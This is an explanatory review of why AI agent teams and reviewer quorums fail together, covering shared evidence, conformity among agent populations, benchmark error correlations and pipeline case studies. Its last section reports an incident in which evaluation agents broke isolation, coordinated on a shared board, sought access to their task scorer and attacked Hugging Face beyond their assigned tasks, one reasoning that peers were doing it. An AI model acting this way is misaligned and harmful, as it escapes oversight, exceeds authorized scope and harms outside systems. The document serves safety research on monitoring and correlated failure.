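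The effective number fell as the models improved because most of the remaining mistakes were ones that every copy made. When one sample of GPT-5.4-mini misread a hinted teammate, the other three samples also did so 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 5.5. Two extra observers halved the failure rate for GPT-5.4-mini but cut it by only about a fifth for Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus team still failed less often, so a low effective number is a reason to doubt the value of the extra copies but doesn't mean the team is worse.

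Over all teammates, including those without a hint, joint failure fell only from 17.8% to 16.2%. About a quarter of teammates had received no hint, and for them, most samples chose the convention listed first in the prompt. With hinted teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort used 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate, and it had an effective number of 1.10.

All the observers read the same transcript, so the table mixes the effect of a shared model with that of shared evidence. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together on 9.0% of hinted teammates. Mixing different Claude models, which also read that transcript, lowered this rate to 7.5% even though the members were less accurate on average, but most of the joint failure remained.

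A single observer's error rate was also a poor guide to whether a team should act on its beliefs. In all 12 Hanabi settings with two or more lives, teams of Claude copies scored lower than equally accurate teams with independent errors, although only six of the differences were statistically significant. In task assignment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right about only half the workers, well below the break-even accuracy, but only 1% of its errors were of the harmful kind, and acting on its beliefs helped at every level of harm tested.

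The researchers preregistered 73 predictions, of which 48 held, three held in part, 21 failed and one went unscored. One of the failures was the single-life Hanabi prediction mentioned earlier, where the measured effect of sharing errors was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. They also predicted that adding the measured effect of all three observers being wrong at once would improve predictions of team scores in 15 of 20 random splits of the data. It did so in only 6, because 250 games were too few to estimate such a small effect. A third failed prediction was that their proposed deployment test, the Blind-Spot Gate, would never approve a harmful module in a new set of trials, but it did so once.

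The prediction that greater accuracy would add little redundancy held for the Claude models. From Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5, individual error fell from 26.0% to 11.5% and joint error from 12.6% to 9.0%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the GPT-5.4-mini results, which were exploratory. All the results come from one family of prompts and a modified card game, and the effective numbers may be quite different for other tasks.

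An exploratory analysis of human forecasters suggests that sharing information can increase joint errors more than sharing a method does. In data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, people who had received the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Pairs of teammates, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. For groups of three, the difference was 21%. Team membership may not have been random, so shared information isn't the only possible explanation.

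### Reviewers who read the same faulty record

In a task from *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. Reviewers should refuse because the copy is still handling three queries, but a monitoring service wrongly reports none. If every reviewer consults that service, they may all approve the deletion, even if they run different models.

The paper proposes counting how many separate faults it would take to produce such an approval:

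1. Draw a graph with arrows from each possible fault source, through the data and tools it affects, to the reviewers it can reach. Each reviewer is also a source of its own mistakes.
2. List the approving coalitions, which are the groups of reviewers just large enough to approve an action.
3. Find the smallest number of sources that together reach every member of at least one approving coalition.

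Suppose A, B and C review the deletion. The table gives the fault-source count for three versions of the graph.

| Evidence that reaches the reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all read the monitoring service | 1 | 1 |
| A reads the monitoring service, B a network log, C the database's own status report | 2 | 3 |
| As in the row above, but one data collector feeds both the monitoring service and the network log | 1 | 2 |

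When reviewers have separate sources, one fault can mislead only one of them, so a wrong majority takes two faults. But A and B both rely on the collector, so one fault there can produce the two votes needed to approve a wrong action. Adding reviewers while still requiring two approvals can't raise the number of faults needed, because A and B can still approve the action by themselves. To raise it, an operator has to give reviewers separate evidence or require more approvals.

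The last two rows could describe the same system before and after someone notices the collector. The paper proves that adding a missing source or arrow to the graph never raises the count and can lower it. An incomplete graph can therefore make a team look safer than it is. As a precaution, the paper recommends treating unknown dependencies as shared, but it acknowledges that this can't prove the graph is complete. Logs of where data came from may be incomplete or forged.

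A simple calculation shows how much a missing collector can matter. Suppose each reviewer's source is wrong on 1% of tasks, a wrong source always misleads its reader, and reviewers make no other mistakes. If the three sources fail independently, the majority is wrong on 0.03% of tasks. If every error in the monitoring service and the network log comes from the collector, each reviewer is still wrong on 1% of tasks, but A and B are always wrong together, so the majority is also wrong on 1%, more than 30 times as often as with independent sources.

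The count is also not a probability. Two unreliable sources may fail together more often than one very reliable source fails alone.

In the paper's simulation, when one fault corrupted the evidence that all three reviewers used, a two-out-of-three vote approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if the reviewers had the same model label and 96.8% if they had different ones. With separate evidence, both figures were 6.7%. But the researchers programmed the chance that a fault would mislead each reviewer, so the simulation confirms their arithmetic but can't establish how real reviewers behave, and it provides little evidence about the benefit of mixing real models.

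The paper supplies a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 of them unsafe, on deletions, security rules, software rollbacks, access rights and compliance. Each task comes with three packages of evidence, and any accurate package is enough to reach the right answer. On unsafe tasks, one package contains a fault. Three reviewers would receive either the same package or different ones, and would use either the same model or different ones. The researchers fixed the tasks and the procedure in advance but report no runs with language models.

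*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar comparison with real language models. Two calls to a model had to approve a proposed action before it went ahead. The table shows how often both calls approved an unsafe action.

| | Both calls use the same source | The calls use independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

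Changing the source cut unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points (95% interval 33 to 48), and changing the model cut them by 11 points (interval 4 to 22). The two effects seemed independent, so an operator could gain from making both changes.

Whether sources matter more than models depends on the faults that the researchers introduced. When the fault was stale data in the shared source, an independent source reduced unsafe approvals from 81.7% to 7.3% with different models. When the researchers degraded every source, the rate was 41.4% even with different models and independent sources. A benchmark with more faults specific to one model would presumably favor changing the model.

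Agreement between agents does not show that their evidence is good. *FinVeriQA* (2026) corrupted the figures in passages that a small model, Mistral-7B, used to answer financial questions. Accuracy fell to zero, but agreement between repeated answers stayed at 0.59. A check that read the same passages missed 65% of the wrong answers, while a check with independent evidence missed 23%. The first check missed more because the wrong figures were in the passages it read, so answers that repeated them matched its evidence. The test had only 60 cases, so these percentages are rough.

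### Agents that follow one another

Faulty evidence can lead even an agent that never communicates with its teammates to a wrong answer. Once agents see each other's choices, those choices become evidence too. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) compares how a model judged security alerts alone and in a population of twelve copies.

Each agent had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it as harmless. Each round had twelve encounters between random pairs. Paired agents chose without seeing each other's current choice, but each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds with only honest agents, the researchers replaced between one and six of them with a committed minority that always dismissed the alert.

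Interaction changed the agents' decisions even before the attack. The researchers used two alerts that differed only in whether one minor log line was missing or had arrived late. Alone, the model dismissed them at similar rates, 39% and 34%, averaged over both orders of the answer options. In honest populations, where agents saw their partners' choices but not their reasons, the rates were about 26% and 54%. Option order explains only part of this change. The solo rates are about 36% and 25% when converted to the option order and sampling temperature used in the populations, so interaction lowered the first rate and more than doubled the second.

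An agent's solo rate changes in a population because its input there also includes what its partners did, which a solo test doesn't cover. Its own choice then becomes part of its partners' input. For the first alert, an agent that remembered no dismissals among its last five partners dismissed the alert 21% of the time. The rate was 35% with three remembered dismissals and 66% with five.

Magistrali and Shani use this response to forecast the effect of an attack. If honest agents dismiss at rate m and k of the twelve agents always dismiss, an honest agent's partners dismiss at the rate

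(k + (11 − k)m) / 11.

This rate determines how many dismissals the agent is likely to remember, and so how often it will dismiss the alert itself. The population should settle where the agent's own dismissal rate equals m. For the first alert, that happens at about 24% with no committed agents and 48% with six.

Honest agents under attack from six committed agents actually reached about 60% by the end of 30 rounds. The estimate was weakest for the conditions the attack created, because the records from honest populations included only 11 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. Forecasts for the second alert were much closer, missing by less than one percentage point with two, four and five committed agents. But the honest agents' dismissal rate varied only from 61% to 68% in those tests, so a constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' tolerance of five points.

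They also counted how often a population was "captured", meaning that at least 75% of its honest agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. With six committed agents and hidden reasons, this happened within 60 rounds in all eight runs. But it also happened in one of eight runs with no committed agents, and in three of eight runs when they repeated that test, so capture isn't proof of an attack.

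Capture could become more common because each agent dismisses more often, or because the agents' choices become more dependent on each other. If the agents chose independently at the forecast dismissal rates, eight runs would produce about 2.5 captures with three committed agents and 5.6 with four. The researchers observed two and three, respectively. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the agents dismissed together more often than their raised individual rates would predict.

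Neither alert had a clearly correct answer, so a dismissal wasn't necessarily a failure. The researchers therefore ran another test with an explicit rule against dismissing an alert when a required audit record is missing. The model broke the rule less than 0.2% of the time when alone and 1.1% of the time in an honest population. The rate stayed at 1.1% when six committed agents gave no reasons, but rose to 4.9% when the six argued for dismissal. Agents still mostly followed the rule and no population was captured, but an agent certified alone to break the rule at most 1% of the time would have exceeded that limit nearly fivefold.

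The prompt told agents that they would earn 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing. The experiment therefore tests where a population ends up when its agents are prompted to conform, not whether they conform by themselves. Every population used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers didn't test models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families in populations because their answers to the alerts were almost all-or-nothing, which left too little variation to calibrate a forecast. Larger models, or agents without a reward for matching, could be much less susceptible.

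Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested influence on a wider range of models. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged whether content was harmful, then judged it again after reading a message in which six simulated peers either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The peers were lines of text in the prompt, not other members of the panel.

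| False alarms on harmless content | Average reviewer | Majority of six reviewers | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers give the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The presence of silent peers raised the average reviewer's error rate by 20 percentage points, so a certificate from solo tests would have been wrong before any peer gave an answer. The models were also much easier to push towards caution than towards leniency. They adopted a peer verdict of "unsafe" about 75% of the time and a verdict of "safe" about 17% of the time. As a result, the wrong message only slightly raised the rate at which the panel missed harmful content, from 6.3% to 7.7%.

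When the peers gave the wrong answer, assuming independence predicted the panel's error rate almost exactly, provided the calculation used the reviewers' new individual error rates. Every item in that condition carried the misleading message. In a working team, such a message might appear on only some tasks. The reviewers would then fail together more often than independence and their average error rates predict, just as they would if some tasks were harder than others.

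## How often existing models fail on the same questions

Public benchmarks test hundreds of models on the same questions, so researchers can look up how often two models fail together without running an experiment like Bhardwaj and colleagues'. These comparisons cover far more models, but nobody controls what the models share, so the comparisons measure the overlap better than they explain it. They also measure wrong answers, which is narrower than measuring deviation, because a model that picks the wrong option in an exam hasn't taken an action. A working agent might look up the answer and avoid the error, or it might act on the error and pass it to its teammates. The correlations are therefore evidence about the models inside agents, but an operator can't use them as co-failure rates for a team.

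### Agreement between models that are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It compares each pair of models within two leaderboards, one from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

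When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

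More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on 74%. Coming from the same company adds two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture adds another eight.

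Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. A rejection isn't necessarily an error, since some résumés fit no job. But an applicant who needs one acceptance fails only if every employer rejects them, just as a team that needs one working agent fails only if every agent fails.

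### The same question or the same wrong answer?

The agreement rate leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. The full calculation has two factors:

P(same wrong answer) = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong).

Suppose A and B each fail on 5% of four-option questions. If they fail independently and pick wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on 0.0025 × 1/3, or 0.083%, of questions. If they fail together on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the total is 0.6%, about seven times as high. More frequent joint failure accounts for a factor of 4 in this increase, and more frequent agreement on the wrong answer accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

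Which quantity an operator needs depends on the failure rule.

| How the team uses its answers | Quantity that matters |
|---|---|
| Every agent's answer must be right | Failing on the same question, which helps this team |
| A reliable test picks out a right answer if any agent gives one | Failing on the same question |
| The team accepts an answer only if A and B both give it | Giving the same wrong answer |
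| The answer given by at least two of three agents wins | Giving the same wrong answer, if the team refers a three-way split to a person |
| Agents vote yes or no | Either, because there is only one wrong answer |

In a three-agent vote, if A and B give different wrong answers and C is right, no answer has a majority. The team can detect this split, so it loses time but doesn't accept a wrong answer. The Six Sigma Agent relies on wrong answers splitting in this way, but a 60% agreement rate suggests that they often don't.

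Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, measured only the first factor. They gave five models 500 everyday calculations in October 2025 and marked each answer right or wrong. The correlations between pairs of models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed on 55% of the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2, which failed on 48%. These figures imply that both failed on about 42% of tasks, compared with 26% if they had failed independently. For the least correlated pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the implied joint failure rate is 28%, compared with 19% under independence. Herambourg and colleagues suggest that combining models could make a system more robust, but they didn't test this.

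*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines the two factors for 38 models on ten benchmarks. It calculates how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, out of the comparisons in which at least one was wrong. The chance baseline accounts for each model's failure rate and for how often other models choose each wrong option on a question.

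Tieman and Markou also measured how similar two models' ordinary writing is by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. But the chance baseline assumes that the two models fail independently, so hard questions alone could produce some of the excess. They acknowledge that the effects of question difficulty and model similarity still need to be separated. They also leave open whether a team of dissimilar models would perform better.

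### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The right-hand column below is calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the models fail independently.

| | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models right | 31.1% | 1.1% |
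| All 15 models wrong | 1.6% | 0.00000003% |
| Majority vote wrong | 15.7% | under 2% |

Compared with a team whose errors were independent, a team that needed all 15 answers to be right would succeed nearly 30 times as often, but a vote among the 15 answers fails at least eight times as often.

The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to correlated errors, which explain why the vote fell so far short of the 98% or more that independent errors would have allowed. But the vote also gives the weakest model as much weight as the strongest. The average member was right on 74.6% of questions, about ten points below the vote.

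At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but that no vote can recover it. This overstates what the group knows, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This is much higher than the 60% on HELM, but the two figures may not be comparable. They give no chance baseline. Also, if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed would count as complete agreement.

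### Why fresh samples repeat the same error

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an operator might hope that several samples from one model would fail independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typically answered each question about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

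error of one answer = model's overall bias + question-level error + residual.

The question-level error is the same for every answer a model gives to a question. The residual is the difference between one answer and the model's average answer to that question.

Within a question, teammates' residuals were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, however, question-level error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Suppose a model's answers to one question average 1,000 times the true value, and two samples are 800 and 1,200 times the true value. Both are badly wrong, even though we can't use the first to predict whether the second will be above or below the average.

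A tester who repeated only that one question would conclude that the samples were independent, and would miss that pairs of samples tend to be far off on the same questions. A joint certificate has to be based on tests of pairs across many questions, because a team in use keeps meeting new tasks. The Fermi result is a measured case of the earlier model with easy and hard tasks, in which agents err independently on any given task but still fail together because some tasks are hard for all of them.

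Averaging 30 samples cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if each model's errors had been unbiased on every question. By the formula for effective sample size, the 30 samples were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Making the sampling more random changed the team's error by at most about 1%. In teams of five agents, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the question-level error almost unchanged.

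Agreement between samples is weak evidence of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students on a graduate course put science questions from the GPQA benchmark to OpenAI's models, with 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

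Different models also shared much of the question-level error. In the Fermi study, the average errors of two models on each question had a mean correlation of 0.827. Extreme quantities inflate this figure. The true answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and every model's estimates are biased towards roughly a million, so all the models miss the extremes in the same direction. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.69 after this bias was removed and the extremes were given less weight.

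A team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of each, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. All the models were fairly small and worked without extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

### Shared training, hard questions or wrong answer keys?

Models may fail on the same questions because they learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. Models that have nothing in common can also fail on the same question because it is hard, and they can choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible. Models may also answer correctly but be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

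Kim and colleagues assume in their chance baseline that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Part of the gap between 33% and 60% may therefore come from questions where some wrong options are more tempting than others. They acknowledge that current measures don't account for this.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, using a stricter baseline that keeps each model's preferences among the letters A to D but breaks the link between its answers and particular questions. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model were both wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of these, compared with 27% to 38% under the baseline. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models. Letter preference therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models may still have been drawn to the same tempting options.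 *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also found a letter preference across 24 models, but that result depended on one small model.

Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations stayed as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. For human forecasters, they cite a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from different questions. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

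The best evidence for shared training is probably that more accurate models agree more, even when they come from different companies. But errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two models answer all of those correctly. On the rest, they fail independently and choose among three wrong options at random. If each model fails on 20% of the rest, the two will give the same answer on 56% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each fails on 5%, that figure rises to 93%, even though the models make the same actual mistake on fewer than one question in 1,000.

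Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions on which the models agreed closely with each other but were far from the key. They found 29, or 5.5% of the total. Four of these had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 lowered the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong keys can't be the main cause of the shared error in their data.

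Flawed questions and wrong answer keys could matter far more when failures are rare. In the Colombian benchmark, every model failed the same five questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute three of these shared failures to ambiguous wording, a disputed doctrine and a document missing from the prompt. The missing document is a realistic common cause, since agents in use may also lack a file they need. Suppose that 1% of the tasks in a certification test have wrong keys. Two agents that do those tasks correctly will both be marked wrong, so they will appear to fail together on at least 1% of all tasks. That is four times the 0.25% expected if two agents with 5% failure rates failed independently. A wrong key can also hide a joint failure if the agents make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Testers should therefore check by hand the tasks on which all agents appear to fail and a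 sample of those on which they all appear to succeed.

### Does a different developer help?

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between model families. In the Fermi study, average errors correlated at 0.833 within families and 0.825 between them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results are compatible if models from different developers overlap heavily and sharing a developer adds a little more. On both leaderboards, models of average accuracy from different companies agreed about 27 percentage points more than chance, and on HELM a shared company added only two points. The Fermi study could easily have missed an effect of that size because it had 105 pairs of models, compared with more than 60,000 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. It also measured the size and direction of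 numerical errors, not the choice of a wrong option.

Closely related models may make more similar errors than other pairs do. In the Fermi study, models of the same generation within a family correlated at 0.871, compared with 0.824 for other pairs, although this comparison was exploratory. On HELM, two Llama models, one apparently built from the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors.

Company names don't always reveal such relatives. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator who paired them for diversity would have gained almost nothing, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

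## Case studies of working pipelines and a large incident

Benchmarks compare models one answer at a time. A working pipeline also has a step that combines the answers, a rule for lost calls and often a person who reviews doubtful cases, and all of these affect how much harm shared failures do. Joint failures were rarer than the independence product predicts in a pipeline that reads chemical hazards, but 3.5 times as common as it predicts in one that sorts security alerts. Far more agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the published figures don't allow a comparison with the independence product.

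### Three models reading chemical hazards

The three chemical readers that Tunctürk and colleagues tested are the last stage of a pipeline. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and the readers, each built on a different model, vote on the hazard statements. No reader failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement, and the table covers the other seven.

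| | Failed runs | Substances with a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 1 of 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 3 of 7 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1 of 7 |

If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, both would have failed in about three runs (30 × 7/69). In fact, they never failed together. Independence was therefore too pessimistic here. From the readers' separate results, Tunctürk and colleagues predicted that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of tasks, while the votes themselves gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%. (These ranges reflect different prior assumptions and leave out sampling error.)

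Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this result if different substances are difficult for the two models, but seven substances are too few to show that they are. Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three substances, and Gemini's failures were all on a fourth. If Gemini's difficult substance were picked at random from the seven, the chance that it would not be one of Qwen's three would be 4/7, or 57%. An analyst who treated every run as a separate task would put the chance of no overlap below 2% and might conclude that the models complement each other.

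A convincing test would need many more substances. If the two models' true failure rates are one seventh and three sevenths, and their failures are independent, both would fail on about 6% of substances. Testers would need to try 48 different substances for the chance of seeing no joint failure to drop below 5%.

The count of zero also depends on how failure is defined. The vote failed only on acetone, when a server error lost Gemini's answer. The two remaining readers then had to agree on every statement, and Qwen left one out. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded lost calls from the readers' failure rates, which is reasonable for judging how well a model reads but not for predicting how often the team fails. If a lost call counts as a failure, two readers failed together once, while 3.4 joint failures would be expected if readers failed independently. A per-agent certificate that excludes lost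 calls would have missed one of the two errors that caused the team's only failure.

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 runs in which a single reader gave a wrong answer, so it would protect an operator who didn't know which model was weakest. It did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes and had an estimated failure rate between 0.05% and 3.6%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance as one observation, the ranges widened to 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the predicted vote, too wide to show which was better.

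The voting step can itself be a common cause of failure, because a faulty vote makes the result wrong however good the readers are. If the step fails with probability v, and the readers' errors produce a wrong result with probability m when it works, the team fails with probability v + (1 − v)m, which is at least v. With v = 5%, the predicted failure range rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, close to that of Gemini alone (8.2% to 12.6%).

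The test also left out errors that the first two agents pass on to all three readers, which may be the most important common cause of failure in this pipeline. Every reader worked from saved copies of the correct pages, so the absence of joint failures in the test is weak evidence about the whole pipeline.

### Sorting security alerts

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a much larger study, *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that agents fail together. The study tested a system that rates network traffic as normal or as a threat of low, medium or high severity. The system has three agents, none of which is a language model. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. Another rates traffic using the labels of the five most similar records in the training data. The third combines the two ratings and decides which cases to send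 to a human analyst.

The forest was wrong on 19.3% of 82,332 test records and the nearest-neighbor agent on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times (95% interval 3.50 to 3.59) the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the forest was wrong, the nearest-neighbor agent was also wrong 69% of the time.

The two agents use very different methods, but they were trained on the same records and use the same 30 features of each one. Both can miss an attack that resembles ordinary traffic in those features. The study is good evidence that agents can fail together without sharing a model. It doesn't separate the effect of shared data from the effect of hard cases, and Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it didn't vary whether the agents shared a model. Its ratio of 3.53 is not an estimate for language-model agents.

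Many systems call in a human reviewer only when the agents disagree, so they miss errors when both agents give the same wrong answer. The study's published counts imply that the agents chose the same wrong rating on about 88% of the records that both got wrong. These cases made up 57.2% of the system's 17,000 errors.

Most of those 17,000 errors overstated the threat, which wastes an analyst's time but doesn't let an attack through. The system understated the threat on 1,793 records, and the agents had agreed on 90.6% of them. That percentage is so high partly because the system takes the more severe rating when the two agents disagree, which removes 92.8% of the underestimates that would otherwise occur in those cases. Without this rule, the agents would have agreed on only about 41% of the underestimates.

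To catch some underestimates, the system also sends a case to an analyst when both agents rate it normal but their combined probabilities are uncertain. This rule flagged 6.8% of records. McDonnell and colleagues assume that the analysts judge every flagged case correctly, in which case the rule would cut underestimates from 2.2% to 1.7% of all records.

They also argue that better agents make review by disagreement less reliable. A larger forest was slightly more accurate (80.7% compared with 80.3%), but it disagreed with the nearest-neighbor agent less often, and the system's underestimates rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because they changed the number of features along with the size of the forest and made only one such comparison on the network data. When they repeated it on hospital data, the correlation between the agents' errors rose only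 from 0.279 to 0.283, well within the margin of error.

On the hospital data, where the agents predicted whether patients would be readmitted, the joint error rate was only 1.30 times the independence product. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the 3.53 for the network data, because the two datasets had different maximum ratios. The forest was wrong on 51% of the hospital cases, so the ratio there couldn't have exceeded 1.95 even if the agents had shared as many errors as possible. The maximum for the network data was 5.1.

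In both settings, McDonnell and colleagues then replaced the nearest-neighbor agent with a support-vector machine, which classifies cases by drawing boundaries between the categories.

| Effect of the replacement | Network traffic | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the two agents' errors (φ) | from 0.61 to 0.52 | from 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Cases on which the agents disagree | from 13.8% to 23.1% | from 45.0% to 21.4% |
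| Underestimates, in percentage points | down 0.64 | up 3.1 |

The same replacement made the agents less alike on network traffic and much more alike on the other task. Nobody could have predicted this from a description of the two methods, so an operator who wants a diverse pair has to test it on the kind of task it will do. Even on network traffic, the system's exact accuracy fell from 79% to 73% as it overstated more threats.

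### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, far outside their assigned tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

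The total of 700 attackers is not enough to prove that the agents failed together. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the total would usually have fallen between about 665 and 735. Dependence affects how widely the total would vary if the same situation arose many times, but not its expected value, and this situation arose only once.

The percentage also depends on which agents are in the denominator. The 700 were at most a few percent of all agents launched. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Agents deciding independently could produce any of these percentages, given a suitable individual probability of joining.

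About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one agent's discovery gave the others a way to extract data. Participation then rose rapidly to over 90%. METR traced messages in which agents shared findings, divided up the work and assigned one another tasks. One agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits the laboratory evidence that agents change their behavior when they learn what others are doing, although none of these agents was rewarded for matching a partner.

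Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the others to consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

But influence wasn't the only thing that could have made these agents act alike. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many also had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the research model's training had overlapped with an earlier period in which agents left one another unauthorized messages. Agents with the same training and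 the same unsolved tasks might well have looked for similar workarounds even if they had never made contact.

The agents' stated reasons don't show how much each cause contributed. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Almost all the agents therefore shared a goal, while far fewer explicitly deferred to others. However, agents with their own reasons for joining could have learned of the opportunity from the board.

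METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to classify these reasons, and didn't have time to check the results in detail. METR found that the model often accepted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. The same problem arises when a reviewer shares a model with the agent whose work it checks.

Testing agents one at a time could have missed two effects of contact between them. An agent working alone would never have received the discovery that hundreds of others then used, so it might have failed much less often. METR also believes that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached even with much more time.

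### How to measure the dependence

METR analyzed only agents that had used the board, so it had no comparison group. Testers could create one by repeating the evaluation in a sealed simulation. They would give many groups of agents the same model and the same mix of tasks, then randomly choose which groups could exchange messages. The difference in the average share of agents that attacked between groups with and without messaging would measure how much contact raises an agent's marginal failure rate.

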